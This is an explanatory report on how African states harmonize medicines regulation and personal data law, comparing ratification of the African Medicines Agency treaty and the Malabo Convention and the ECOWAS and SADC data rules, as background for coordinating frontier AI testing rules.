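# Regional harmonization of medicines and data law in Africa, and its lessons for coordinating AI rules

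## Regional harmonization and the four African cases

Regional harmonization is the process of making neighbouring countries' legal or technical requirements the same, or at least compatible. In Africa, the need for it is easiest to see in medicines. To sell a medicine in a country, a company needs the national regulator's permission, called a marketing authorization. To sell it across the continent, the company faces up to 55 separate systems, each with its own forms, fees and timetable. Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026) report in *The African Medicines Agency* that approval times for the same generic medicine have sometimes differed by several years between neighbouring states.

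Many of the regulators also lack the staff to review an application properly. Reviewing a new medicine takes pharmacologists, toxicologists and clinicians, because a full application covers how the company makes it, how pure and stable it is, and what happened to the patients who took it in trials. South Sudan's regulator had 16 staff in 2022, for a country of about 11 million people. *Strengthening National Regulatory Authorities in Africa* (2025) explains that the World Health Organization (WHO) rates national regulators on a scale of maturity levels from 1 to 4, where level 3 marks a stable and effective system. Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3 in August 2026, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026).

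African governments have responded by creating the African Medicines Agency, a continental body that coordinates the work of national regulators. In allAfrica's *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation*, the agency's Director General recalled a vaccine manufacturer who asked whether the agency could open several markets without a completely separate process in each, and added that manufacturers in continental pilot programmes often had to rework their applications several times before they were complete. AMATA (2025), an alliance that campaigns for the agency's treaty, blamed uneven regulatory capacity for delaying patients' access to good medicines and for their continued exposure to substandard and falsified ones.

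Personal data law raises a similar problem. A bank with customers in five countries may answer to five data protection authorities, the national bodies that supervise how personal data is handled and can investigate and penalize violations. If one of those countries has no such authority, the bank's customers there have no specialized body to complain to.

### The African Union, ECOWAS and SADC

The African Union is an organization of 55 states headquartered in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Its heads of state meet as the Assembly, which adopts treaties. The African Union Commission is its permanent staff, and the Commission's chairperson keeps the official record of which states have joined each treaty.

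Africa also has regional economic communities, blocs of neighbouring states that each have their own treaty and institutions. The African Union recognizes eight of them as its building blocks, listed in *Regional Economic Communities* by the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA). The idea of building blocks comes from the Abuja Treaty of 1991, whose parties agreed to strengthen the communities and gradually merge their activities into a single African Economic Community, as UNECA's *Key Pillars of Africa’s Regional Integration* sets out.

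The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) was founded in 1975 to promote economic cooperation. It later became a political authority as well, and imposed sanctions after military coups in its member states. Three members under military rule, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, left in January 2025, which cut the bloc from 15 states to 12 (DW, *ECOWAS loses membership of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger*, 2025). The Southern African Development Community (SADC) has 16 members, which extend from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania to South Africa and include several island states in the Indian Ocean.

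A state joins and leaves each of these communities separately from the African Union. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, for example, have left ECOWAS but remain on the list of parties to the African Medicines Agency treaty that Ismail and colleagues compiled for December 2025. Most states also belong to more than one community. In a 2022 analysis for the Institute for Security Studies, *Africa’s mishmash of regional blocs doesn’t add enough value*, Liesl Louw-Vaudran counted 106 memberships across the eight communities and two other regional bodies, and argued that the overlap stretches governments' capacity and divides their loyalties. For a medicines regulator, the overlap means more meetings and possibly two sets of guidelines. Tanzania belongs to both SADC and the East African Community, which each run joint reviews of medicines.

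The African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has led the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative since 2009. The initiative aims to move gradually from 55 countries regulating medicines on their own to five regional communities that support the African Medicines Agency.

### How a treaty takes effect

An African Union treaty goes through six stages before it can affect patients or companies: adoption, signature, ratification, deposit, entry into force and domestication. The medicines treaty and Cameroon's part in it show how the first five work.

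The Assembly adopted the treaty on 11 February 2019. Adoption settles the text but does not bind any state. A state may then sign to signal that it means to join. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and it follows whatever approval the national constitution requires. Cameroon's president ratified the treaty through *Decree No. 2021/440 of 20 August 2021* (Presidency of Cameroon, 2021). The state must then deposit the ratification document with the African Union Commission, which Cameroon did on 5 October 2021. Its deposit was the fifteenth, and the treaty entered into force on 5 November, as Ghana News Agency's *African Medicines Agency treaty enters into force* (2021) reported.

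Ratifications count towards a treaty's entry into force only once they are deposited. The African Medicines Agency treaty takes effect 30 days after the fifteenth deposit, according to the African Union's *African Medicine Agency (AMA) Treaty* (2020). An infographic that the African Union issued while the treaty was still pending shows that fifteen states had ratified it, but six had not yet deposited their ratifications, so the treaty had no legal force. Cape Verde ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's data protection treaty, in November 2020 but did not deposit until February 2022, according to the African Union's status list (2024). The same list has no signature date for Senegal, which ratified in 2016. A state may join a treaty without signing it first, which lawyers call accession.

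A treaty in force binds only the states that have deposited their ratifications. With a threshold of fifteen, it can take effect while 40 of the African Union's 55 members are not bound by it.

Even in a state that has joined, a treaty may change nothing, because most of these treaties work through national law. Turning an international or regional obligation into national law is called domestication. In some countries, many of them former British colonies, a treaty has no effect in the courts until parliament passes a statute. In others, a ratified treaty becomes national law more or less automatically, but this helps little when the treaty mainly requires states to legislate. The Malabo Convention, which the African Union (2014) adopted, is a treaty of this kind. Article 8 requires each party to set up a legal framework for personal data, and Article 11 requires it to establish an independent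 data protection authority. Under Article 12, that national authority can issue warnings, impose fines and withdraw permission to process data.

The convention is in force and binds a state that has ratified it, even if that state has passed no statute and created no authority. If a hospital there leaks its patients' records, the patients have no authority to complain to, and nobody has the power to fine the hospital.

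The medicines treaty has a similar gap. Its parties must cooperate and share information, but, as Ismail and colleagues point out, the agency's assessments take effect only through national regulators and the statutes that govern them. If a country's medicines act requires the regulator to fully review every product itself, a favourable opinion from the agency saves the company no time there.

### The ladder of coordination

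Countries can coordinate loosely or tightly, and each degree of coordination has different savings and drawbacks. Without any coordination, a manufacturer that wants to sell one tablet in six countries prepares six different files, and each country's regulator reviews its own file and decides separately. The arrangements below run from the loosest to the tightest.

- Shared standards: the six countries ask for the same tests and the same file format. The manufacturer writes one file, but six regulators still review it in full. Most African cooperation on data law stops at this point, with common rules that each national authority applies alone.
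- Work sharing: the regulators divide the labour. One may examine the manufacturing data while another inspects the factory, and they exchange their reports. Each then draws its own conclusions.
- Reliance: a regulator uses another regulator's assessment in reaching its own decision, for which it stays responsible. One regulator reviews the tablet in full, and the other five check that they are dealing with the same product and that the findings suit their own patients. Reliance depends on trust. By mid-2023 the regulators in at least three regional communities had signed memoranda to recognize one another's inspection and assessment reports, according to Ismail and colleagues.
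- Joint assessment: regulators from the six countries review the application together and end with a shared recommendation. Each country then decides for itself whether to follow it, and when.
- Central decision: one body decides for all six. The European Union does this for certain medicines. The European Medicines Agency carries out the scientific evaluation, and a single authorization then holds in all 27 member states.

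In practice programmes combine several of these. The medicines scheme in SADC, for instance, involves harmonized requirements, work sharing and joint assessment at once.

Different savings come at different steps of the ladder. The manufacturer's paperwork falls from six files to one as soon as the countries share standards, and the scientific work falls a good deal with work sharing and reliance. The number of legal decisions stays at six even with joint assessment. It drops to one only with a central decision, which is also the only step at which a government gives up the power to refuse. This largely explains why none of the African programmes goes that far. The African Medicines Agency gives scientific opinions and issues no binding marketing authorizations. Ismail and colleagues, some of whom work for the agency, argue that respect for national sovereignty was critical to getting states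 to ratify the agency's treaty. As a result, a manufacturer with a good joint recommendation may still have to wait for the slowest national office.

### The four cases

The African Medicines Agency is a specialized agency of the African Union in Kigali, Rwanda. The agency says it started work in October 2025. Its functions under its treaty include coordinating joint reviews of clinical trial applications, taking part in factory inspections, sharing information about falsified products and advising on applications for priority medicines. It does not replace national regulators.

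The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection is known as the Malabo Convention because the Assembly adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. It entered into force in June 2023. It also covers electronic commerce and cybercrime, but its chapter on personal data is the one relevant to this comparison.

In 2010, the ECOWAS heads of state adopted a supplementary act on personal data protection, which is attached to the bloc's treaty and binds its member states. National regulators in the region also review some medicine applications jointly, and the bloc's health agency, the West African Health Organisation, coordinates the reviews.

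SADC has mostly chosen looser forms of harmonization. Its medicines scheme, ZaZiBoNa, is named after its founders, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. It began in 2013 as a collaboration among regulators, and the region's health ministers endorsed it a year later. According to SADC (2024), manufacturers can now prepare a single submission for the nine actively participating states. For personal data, SADC has a non-binding model law that states may copy into their own legislation.

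| Case | Subject | Legal form | Date | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Medicines Agency | Medicines and other medical products | Treaty that creates a standing agency | Adopted 2019, in force 2021 | 31 of 55 African Union states (February 2026) |
| Malabo Convention | Personal data, cybersecurity, electronic commerce | Treaty | Adopted 2014, in force 2023 | 16 of 55 African Union states (July 2024) |
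| ECOWAS programmes | Personal data; medicines | Binding supplementary act (data); joint reviews by regulators (medicines) | 2010 (data); mid-2010s (medicines) | 12 states since January 2025, 15 before |
| SADC programmes | Medicines; personal data | Joint reviews by regulators (medicines); model law (data) | 2013 (both) | 16 states, nine of them active in the medicines reviews |

The figure for the African Medicines Agency is from Health Policy Watch's *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty ‘Without Delay’*.

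### Three tests

The same three questions apply to every case. Did states join? Did national law or national decisions change? Did anyone enforce the rule?

What counts as joining depends on the legal form. States join the two African Union treaties by depositing a ratification. ECOWAS members fall under the supplementary act because they belong to the bloc, so their number is weak evidence of enthusiasm for data protection. A model law has no parties, so it is more useful to ask which states drew on it. Ratification can also understate cooperation. Ismail and colleagues stress that several states that have not ratified the medicines treaty still send experts to its technical committees and joint reviews.

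Change here means something a citizen or a company could notice. In data law, that would be a new statute or an authority with staff and a budget. In medicines, it would be a marketing authorization that follows a joint recommendation, preferably sooner than the country would have granted it alone. Showing that regional harmonization caused such a change is difficult. South Africa passed its data protection law in 2013, the year before the Assembly adopted the Malabo Convention, so the convention cannot have caused it. For later statutes, the date is weak evidence of the convention's influence unless the drafters adopted the regional text or said they were following it.

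Enforcement can target a company, through a fine, a recall or a refused authorization, or a state that promised a law and never passed one. An absence of penalties may mean that everyone complied or that nobody was checking. Telling which requires knowing whether an authority had the power and staff to act, and whether it used them.

These questions about medicines and data law matter here because of a newer problem, frontier AI. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a small number of companies make them. A company can offer such a model to users in most of the world on the same day, but few governments have the experts and computing power to test it for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Many states therefore want common rules on testing and on reporting accidents, so that each doesn't have to examine every model alone.

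## Ratification of the two African Union treaties

The African Medicines Agency treaty and the Malabo Convention are useful to compare because the same Assembly adopted both and each needed fifteen deposits to enter into force. The medicines treaty reached fifteen in less than three years, while the Malabo Convention took almost nine.

### Drafting and adoption

The Malabo Convention started with communications ministers. Diplo's timeline, *The Malabo Convention* (2024), begins with the Oliver Tambo Declaration of 2009 and an endorsement by the African Union summit in 2010. The first draft followed in 2011, and its title mentioned only confidence and security in cyberspace. According to Akamo (2022), an expert group adopted the text in September 2012, and the Executive Council, which consists mostly of foreign ministers, approved it in January 2013. Opponents started an online petition against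 the draft that year. Justice ministers validated the legal text in 2014, and the Assembly adopted it on 27 June of that year, with personal data protection added to the title.

Under the 2009 harmonization initiative, national regulators in the East African Community and other regions began to review applications jointly. Governments then endorsed a continental agency to build on this work, and the Assembly adopted the medicines treaty on 11 February 2019.

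### Deposits since adoption

The African Union's *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the Treaty* (2023) gives the dates of each state's steps towards joining the medicines treaty. Rwanda made the first deposit on 6 January 2020, eleven months after adoption. Cameroon made the fifteenth on 5 October 2021, 967 days (2.65 years) after adoption, an average of about 5.7 deposits a year.

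According to the African Union's list, Senegal was the first country to deposit its ratification of the Malabo Convention, in August 2016, more than two years after adoption. Mauritania made the fifteenth deposit on 9 May 2023, 8.87 years after adoption, for an average of about 1.7 deposits a year.

The threshold cannot explain the difference, because both treaties required fifteen ratifications. The waiting period was also the same. The Malabo Convention entered into force on 8 June 2023, thirty days after Mauritania's deposit, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*. A high threshold can discourage governments from ratifying early, since they may doubt that the treaty will ever take effect, but that doubt would have affected both treaties equally.

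Counting deposits at the same age shows the gap more clearly than the averages do.

| Years since adoption | Deposits, medicines treaty | Deposits, Malabo Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 |
| 4 | 23 | 2 |

Most of the gap opened in these early years. The Malabo Convention received its second deposit, from Mauritius, in March 2018 and thirteen more in a little over five years, about 2.5 a year. The medicines treaty slowed after its quick start, going from 23 deposits by September 2022 to 33 ratifications by July 2026, about 2.6 a year. So once the quickest states had joined, the two treaties grew at much the same pace, though the medicines treaty started from a far higher number.

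Between the adoption of the medicines treaty in February 2019 and the deposit of its fifteenth ratification, six states deposited ratifications of the Malabo Convention. The governments and world events were the same for both treaties during that period.

### Current membership

By July 2026, 33 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the medicines treaty, according to the agency's Director General, Delese Mimi Darko (Adepoju, 2026, *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*). Health Policy Watch's *Thirty-nine of the AU's 55 Member States Are Now Aligned* gives the same total and lists Kenya and Cape Verde among the latest to ratify. Six more states have signed without ratifying, and sixteen have done neither.

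The count for the Malabo Convention is less certain. The African Union's list of 8 July 2024 shows sixteen deposits, the last by São Tomé and Príncipe in February 2024. Some later reports give higher numbers. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026) says that the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Madagascar and Lesotho have ratified, which would make nineteen. Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* (2026) puts the total at twenty without naming the states. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still gave sixteen in October 2025.

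Of the three states that Tech Hive Advisory names, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has the best documented deposit. *La ratification par la RDC de la Convention de Malabo* (Kandolo, 2025) dates it to 27 June 2025, exactly eleven years after the Assembly adopted the convention, and counts the country as the nineteenth to join. Madagascar passed a law authorizing its accession, and its digital ministry announced the accession in late June 2024 (Quenum, 2024, *Madagascar Joins the Malabo Convention on Cyber Security*). The African Union's list from a week or two later omits Madagascar and shows Lesotho only as a signatory, with a date in November 2023. Tech Hive Advisory gives no deposit date for either country.

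A report of ratification is weak evidence of a deposit, as Benin's case shows. Its parliament approved a ratification law in January 2024, and a news site ran the headline *Benin Ratifies Malabo Convention on Cybersecurity* (Quenum, 2024). Nearly six months later, the official list had only Benin's 2015 signature. The best-supported current count is therefore sixteen listed deposits plus the Congolese one, with two or three further states likely.

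Kenya has joined the medicines treaty but not the Malabo Convention. Its Cabinet approved accession to Malabo in 2025, and its data protection authority ran a consultation from 18 September to 6 October of that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* (2025). Naliaka (2026) reported in *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* that the accession was still waiting for the National Assembly in September 2026. It may not have reached the Assembly, since the Convention is not among the 76 treaties, policy papers and agreements listed as of 20 August in the National Assembly's *Sessional Papers/Treaties/Protocols Tracker 2026* (2026).

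### States in both treaties

If some governments ratify whatever the African Union adopts, the same states should appear on the ratification lists of both treaties. The official lists can be compared as of 14 February 2023, the date of the medicines list.

| On 14 February 2023 | Deposited for Malabo | Not deposited for Malabo |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited for the medicines treaty | 7: Ghana, Guinea, Mauritius, Namibia, Niger, Rwanda, Senegal | 16: Algeria, Benin, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Chad, Egypt, Gabon, Lesotho, Mali, Morocco, Sahrawi Republic, Seychelles, Sierra Leone, Tunisia, Uganda, Zimbabwe |
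| Not deposited for the medicines treaty | 6: Angola, Cape Verde, Congo, Mozambique, Togo, Zambia | 26, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania |

Seven states had joined both treaties. If joining one had nothing to do with joining the other, the expected overlap would be between five and six (13 × 23 ÷ 55). So there is little sign of a group of habitual ratifiers. Angola, Mozambique and Zambia put the data and cybercrime treaty first, while Algeria, Egypt and Uganda put the medicines treaty first.

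Most of Africa's large states are not parties to the Malabo Convention. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) lists Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa as non-parties, and argues that without them the convention lacks credibility as a continental standard. South Africa signed in February 2023 and Nigeria in January 2024, but neither had ratified by July 2024.

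More countries in the same group have ratified the medicines treaty. Algeria, Egypt and Morocco had all deposited their ratifications by April 2022, and Kenya has ratified since. South Africa is still not a party, which Darko regards as a loss to both sides because the country has regulatory capacity and manufactures products that other countries buy. Nigeria had not signed by February 2023, and Ethiopia had signed but not ratified.

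### Slow national procedures

Officials usually blame procedure for the delays. In February 2022, journalists asked the African Union's health commissioner, Cessouma Minata Samate, why Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had not signed the medicines treaty. Samate answered that each country has its own rules and that ratification must pass through parliament, but declined to speak for Ethiopia, according to Health Policy Watch's *Thirty African Countries Now Back Africa Medicines Agency Treaty*. Ethiopia signed less than three months later. Darko gave a similar explanation in 2026 and added that many states that have not ratified want to join. Both officials represent institutions that need these governments' goodwill, so they had reason to be tactful.

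Procedure can't explain the gap between the two treaties, because a state sends both through the same parliament and law officers. Six of the seven states that appear in both columns above were quicker with the medicines treaty. Rwanda deposited its ratification eleven months after the Assembly adopted that treaty, but more than five years after it adopted the Malabo Convention. Niger took two and a half years over medicines and nearly eight over Malabo. Only Senegal was slower with medicines, taking about three years, compared with two for Malabo. This comparison somewhat overstates how quickly states ratified the medicines treaty, since a list drawn up four years after adoption cannot include states that took longer. The table of deposits at equal ages avoids this problem and shows an equally large difference.

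Some states also finished the process quickly. Mauritius signed and ratified the medicines treaty on the same day, 21 September 2021, and deposited its ratification nine days later. Uganda went from signature to deposit in 32 days. By contrast, Mauritania signed the Malabo Convention in February 2015 and took eight years to ratify it, in April 2023, though little in a ratification procedure needs that long. It then deposited its ratification within three weeks.

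Parliamentary approval is often the quicker part of ratification, where the dates are detailed enough to tell. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, President Félix Tshisekedi asked the government in October 2022 to prepare ratification of the Malabo Convention, and ministers approved a bill that December, according to Data Protection Africa's *Democratic Republic of Congo*. The National Assembly approved it on 4 April 2023. The country deposited its instrument of ratification almost 27 months later.

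In Kenya, ministers tabled the medicines treaty on 1 December 2022 and the Assembly adopted it on 13 April 2023. But Health Policy Watch lists Kenya among the most recent states to ratify, which suggests that most of the delay came after the vote. The Assembly approved a United Nations agreement on the high seas within six weeks in 2025. Much of the delay to the medicines treaty happened inside the executive, where a minister who cared about the treaty could have shortened the wait.

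The African Union treats slow ratification as a general problem and has a ministerial committee on the subject. Its *Progress Report of the Ministerial Committee on the Challenges of Ratification* (2025) covers the committee's fifth ordinary session, held in Malabo in July 2025.

### One subject or three

The medicines treaty covers one field, while the Malabo Convention covers personal data, electronic commerce and cybercrime. Chatham House's 2025 commentary attributes much of the delay to this structure, because African countries have generally passed separate laws on data and on cybersecurity, and they differ in how they define cybercrime and handle evidence. A government that wants the data chapter must also accept the cybercrime chapter, so an objection from the interior ministry can delay ratification even when the communications ministry supports it.

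A state that joins the Malabo Convention also takes on more legislative work. A 2016 comparison of cybercrime treaties by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, found that only 12 of 54 African countries had basic cybercrime provisions in law. Most of the others would have had to write these provisions, a data protection law and rules for electronic commerce.

According to Kandolo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo still has to add several offences to its criminal law to comply with the convention, even though it adopted a digital code in 2023. It may also have to reform its data protection authority, because the convention requires an independent body and a ministerial order of August 2024 gave that role to the telecommunications regulator. The medicines treaty requires much less at the outset, mainly that countries contribute to the budget and take part in the agency's work.

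This explains why states with few digital laws might hesitate. States that already have such laws hesitate because they see little to gain from ratifying. Supporters of ratification in Kenya told Naliaka that officials widely believe Kenya's own laws are more modern than the convention. According to Chatham House, several African governments also cited the Malabo Convention's inadequacy as a reason for supporting a new United Nations treaty on cybercrime.

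The complaint that the convention is outdated is partly justified. Youth Democracy Cohort, which campaigns for ratification, concedes that the convention defines neither a personal data breach nor pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The text also predates most current concerns about artificial intelligence. Its supporters disagree about how much this matters. Kandolo argues that principles such as consent and limited retention apply to any technology, and that calling the convention obsolete goes too far. Diallo (2024), in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, puts more weight on the need to update it. Each year without ratification makes the text more dated and gives the next government another reason to wait. The Kenyan supporters answer that a state must be a party to the convention before it can propose amendments.

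The 2013 petition is a weaker explanation for slow ratification. The draft had organized opponents before any state could ratify it, but they did not prevent its adoption, and governments' later complaints concern outdated or missing provisions. Showing that the petition slowed ratification would require a government that gave the petitioners' arguments as its reason for staying out, and there is no record of one among the states whose reasons are known.

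### Benefits for parties

Darko's main argument for ratifying the medicines treaty is that the benefits go to members. A country has to be a party to benefit from the agency's central review of a new vaccine through the general pathway. The agency's legal basis also allows it to build capacity only with states that have ratified. Each party owes a seed contribution of $100,000, a small sum for a government. Health Policy Watch reported that Seychelles gave double that amount in February 2026.

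A state loses much less by staying out of the Malabo Convention, because the most useful thing about the convention is its text, which any country can copy. Madagascar did so nine years before it decided to join. Its data protection law of January 2015 drew on the convention and created a national data protection commission, according to the National Assembly of Madagascar's *Loi n° 2024-004* (2024). Parties do gain a basis for legal assistance and information sharing with each other, which Kandolo regards as a real benefit. That benefit has been modest, because it depends on how many states have joined, and the convention has sixteen members, with most of the large economies outside.

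The timing complicates this explanation. The agency began work only in October 2025, but 23 states had deposited their instruments by September 2022, so they were acting on a promise of later benefits. The line between members and outsiders is also not strict, since states that have not ratified still send experts to technical committees and joint reviews, as Ismail and colleagues noted. The reserved benefit is probably a better argument for the remaining 22 states to join than an explanation of why the first 23 did.

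### Regulators who already knew each other

Because of the joint work that began in 2009, each capital had officials who understood the medicines treaty's purpose and could explain it to a minister. The Malabo Convention had no such officials, since few countries had a data protection authority in 2014.

The countries that reviewed medicines together earliest have a mixed record of joining the treaty, though they should have joined first if this shared work drove ratification. Of the four founders of ZaZiBoNa, the southern African review scheme, Namibia and Zimbabwe had deposited by September 2021, while Botswana and Zambia had not signed by February 2023. In the East African Community, whose joint reviews encouraged the whole project, Rwanda was the first African state to deposit, and Uganda followed in 2021. By February 2023, Tanzania had only signed, and Kenya's only formal step had been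 to table the treaty in parliament.

Regulators could also be an obstacle. Darko told Adepoju that some feared the agency would replace them, and the agency responded by writing its five-year strategy with the heads of the national regulators. A working relationship made that reassurance possible, and it may have done more to keep regulators from opposing the treaty than to speed up governments that already supported it.

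### Rival treaties on cybercrime and data

A state that wants to cooperate on cybercrime can instead join the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention), which is open to countries outside Europe. It had 82 parties after Papua New Guinea joined, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Chatham House counted thirteen African ratifications by October 2025, only three fewer than it counted for Malabo. Morocco, for example, has been a party since 2018, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), but is not on the Malabo list.

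Kenya's Cabinet approved the Malabo Convention in 2025, before it approved the Budapest Convention, but Malabo then fell behind. The Council of Europe invited Kenya to accede to Budapest in October 2024. The invitation opens the way to more support from the organization's cybercrime projects, according to its *Kenya, Malawi and Papua New Guinea invited to accede to the Convention* (2024). Council of Europe officials later met Kenya's minister for information and communications, who backed ratification, as People Daily's *Kabogo* reported. The Cabinet approved accession to Budapest on 12 February 2026, according to Mwanaspoti's *Kenya to share cybercrime information with 76 nations*, and ministers tabled it in the Assembly on 2 July.

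Budapest does not necessarily keep states out of Malabo. Senegal and Mauritius were the first two states to deposit their ratifications of Malabo. By August 2016 Mauritius was already a party to Budapest and Senegal had been invited to join, which it later did. The pattern is similar for data protection, where the Council of Europe's treaty, Convention 108, is also open to states outside the Council. Cape Verde, Mauritius and Senegal have joined both it and Malabo, while Morocco and Tunisia have joined only Convention 108. States that are keen on international digital rules tend to join several treaties. Competition from other treaties probably matters most when a government has time to process only one. Such a government can expect training and far more partners from Budapest.

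The United Nations cybercrime convention opened for signature in October 2025, too late to explain the pace of Malabo ratifications in the first nine years, but it may slow any further ones. Twenty-one African states signed it when it opened. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and the United Nations treaty record shows 79 signatories and three parties. Algeria chaired the committee that drafted it and Nigeria was a vice-chair, and neither was on the list of Malabo parties.

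### Advocacy and the pandemic

The medicines treaty had people whose job was to get it ratified. The African Union appointed Michel Sidibé, a former head of the United Nations AIDS programme, as special envoy. According to Health Policy Watch's reporting at the time, he was already in post when the treaty entered into force. The AMATA alliance brought together patients, academics, civil society groups and industry. The African Union also published scorecards, including *African Medicines Agency (AMA)* (2022), that sorted member states by their progress towards ratification.

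While the treaty was still pending, six states had ratified it but not deposited their ratifications: Benin, Cameroon, Gabon, Morocco, Niger and Tunisia. Five had deposited them by 13 October 2021. Some would have done so without a reminder. But a reminder is most likely to work at the deposit stage, because the political decision has been made and the state only has to send a document to Addis Ababa.

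The Commission was also inviting bids to host the agency's headquarters and had extended the deadline to 15 October 2021, according to an African Union statement. This gave governments that hoped to host the agency, or to have a say in the choice, another reason to be members by then. Mauritius, Gabon, Cameroon, Chad and Tunisia all deposited their instruments of ratification between 30 September and 13 October. The timing only suggests a link, since no government is on record as connecting its ratification to the bidding.

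The campaign continued in February 2026, when African leaders meeting in Addis Ababa called on all 55 members to ratify, according to ENA's *AMA Urges All 55 AU Member States to Ratify Treaty* (2026). In September, AMATA (2026) asked governments to deposit their ratifications and write the treaty into national law. Yet since 2022 ratifications have come at less than half their early rate, even though the envoy and the alliance are still at work. Advocacy seems to work better on states that are already willing than on reluctant ones.

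The Malabo Convention also has advocates, but they began, or at least became visible, later. allAfrica's *Gambia* reports that digital rights campaigners called for ratification in October 2025, and the Kenyan policy brief that Naliaka describes dates from 2026. Both came after the convention had entered into force.

Covid-19 probably also sped up ratification of the medicines treaty. Only Rwanda had deposited its ratification before the pandemic reached Africa. The other fourteen of the first fifteen deposits came during the pandemic, when ministers were dealing daily with vaccine approvals and falsified products, and eleven of those fourteen came between February and October 2021. The pandemic also moved business and government online, which gave states a reason to care about data and cybercrime, but the Malabo Convention gained only a few members in those years. The health emergency probably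 made a medicines regulator seem more urgent than any data breach has made privacy law seem. It is impossible to know how quickly the medicines treaty would have gained members without the pandemic.

### What two treaties cannot prove

The medicines treaty had a narrow subject, an existing technical programme, an envoy, benefits for members and a pandemic. The Malabo Convention had none of these to the same degree. Because the two treaties differ in so many ways, their ratification dates cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap. The comparison only rules out the threshold as an explanation and makes slow parliaments and a general reluctance to ratify unlikely ones.

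The African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters* allows a rough comparison with other treaties. Most of the treaties adopted since 2000 for which its table gives an entry into force took between one and six years. By that standard the medicines treaty, at 2.7 years, was fairly quick but ordinary, and the Malabo Convention looks like the exception. However, this group leaves out treaties that never entered into force. The Assembly adopted five other treaties on the same day as the Malabo Convention, and the table gives an entry into force for only one of them, a charter on local government, after four and a half years. The table has gaps, including the dates for both treaties compared here, so this evidence is inconclusive, but it suggests that Malabo was less exceptional among its contemporaries than it looks beside the medicines treaty.

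The African Continental Free Trade Area agreement is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that a broad subject slows ratification. It covers trade in goods and services across the whole continent, which affects more ministries than cybercrime does, yet it entered into force fourteen months after its adoption in March 2018. Its members give one another tariff cuts that outsiders do not receive, so the case fits the argument that reserving benefits for members speeds ratification better than the argument that a narrow subject does. But many heads of state also personally backed the agreement, and a third case with its own peculiarities does not rule out most of the explanations.

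## Regional data rules in ECOWAS and SADC

The Malabo Convention binds only the states that ratify it, and most have not. ECOWAS and SADC set common data rules without waiting for ratifications. ECOWAS adopted an act that binds all its members, while SADC produced a voluntary model law. By 2024 about three quarters of ECOWAS states and four fifths of SADC states had a data protection law, so the binding act did not lead to more legislation than the model law.

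### How the ECOWAS act binds members

ECOWAS used to make its most important rules through protocols and conventions, which took full effect only after enough governments had ratified them. In June 2006 the heads of state amended the bloc's treaty with a protocol, ECOWAS (2006), that created supplementary acts. The heads of state adopt these acts by unanimity, consensus or a two-thirds majority. Article 9 makes the acts binding on member states and "directly applicable" there, which means a national court can apply them even if parliament has passed no statute to carry them out.

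The new system still depended partly on ratification, because the 2006 protocol took effect provisionally on signature but needed nine ratifications to take effect definitively. It also obliged governments to make any constitutional and legislative changes needed to apply it fully. In countries such as the Gambia and Sierra Leone, where courts traditionally apply a treaty only after parliament has enacted it, a judge may hesitate to apply an ECOWAS act directly. In *Data Protection*, the data privacy law specialists Cottier and Greenleaf (2022) listed the data act among the binding instruments in force but put a question mark after "directly applicable".

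The heads of state adopted the data act in Abuja on 16 February 2010. The signature pages of ECOWAS (2010) name thirteen governments and leave out Guinea and Niger. Under the 2006 rules, the act still binds both, because an act binds every member state, whether or not it signed.

Article 48 of the ECOWAS data act makes entry into force depend on publication in the bloc's official journal and in the official gazette of each member state. The 2006 protocol requires the Commission and every member state to publish a new act, but makes entry into force depend only on the Commission's publication. Read literally, Article 48 would let one government delay the act for everyone by leaving it out of its gazette. Lawyers nevertheless treat the act as in force.

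### What the act requires and what it leaves open

Article 2 requires each member state to establish a legal framework for personal data, and Article 14 requires each to set up an independent data protection authority, but neither sets a deadline. Article 14 also weakens its own requirement by adding that any state without an authority "shall be encouraged to establish one".

The act is more specific about what an authority must be able to do. The authority receives declarations from organizations before they process personal data, and certain sensitive uses need its approval in advance, including processing genetic data, biometric data and national identification numbers. It can investigate complaints, send sworn officials to check how organizations handle data, and suspend processing in an emergency. If an organization ignores a formal notice, the authority can withdraw its authorization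 or fine it. Members of the authority may not sit in government, run businesses or own shares in information or telecommunications companies, and they take no instructions from anyone.

Under the ECOWAS data protection act, governments control almost everything that determines whether a national authority works. They choose its members and set its budget, which has no required minimum. The act does not specify the size of fines or a time limit for the authority's decisions. It also lets states write their own exemptions for defence, public security and criminal investigation. A government could comply with the act by creating an authority with three employees and no money for inspections.

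Direct applicability does not fill these gaps. A Liberian court could in theory apply Article 34, which prohibits marketing messages to people who have not agreed to receive them, even though Liberia had no data protection law in 2024. But no court can create the data protection authority that Article 14 requires, and without one a Liberian company has no regulator to send its declarations to.

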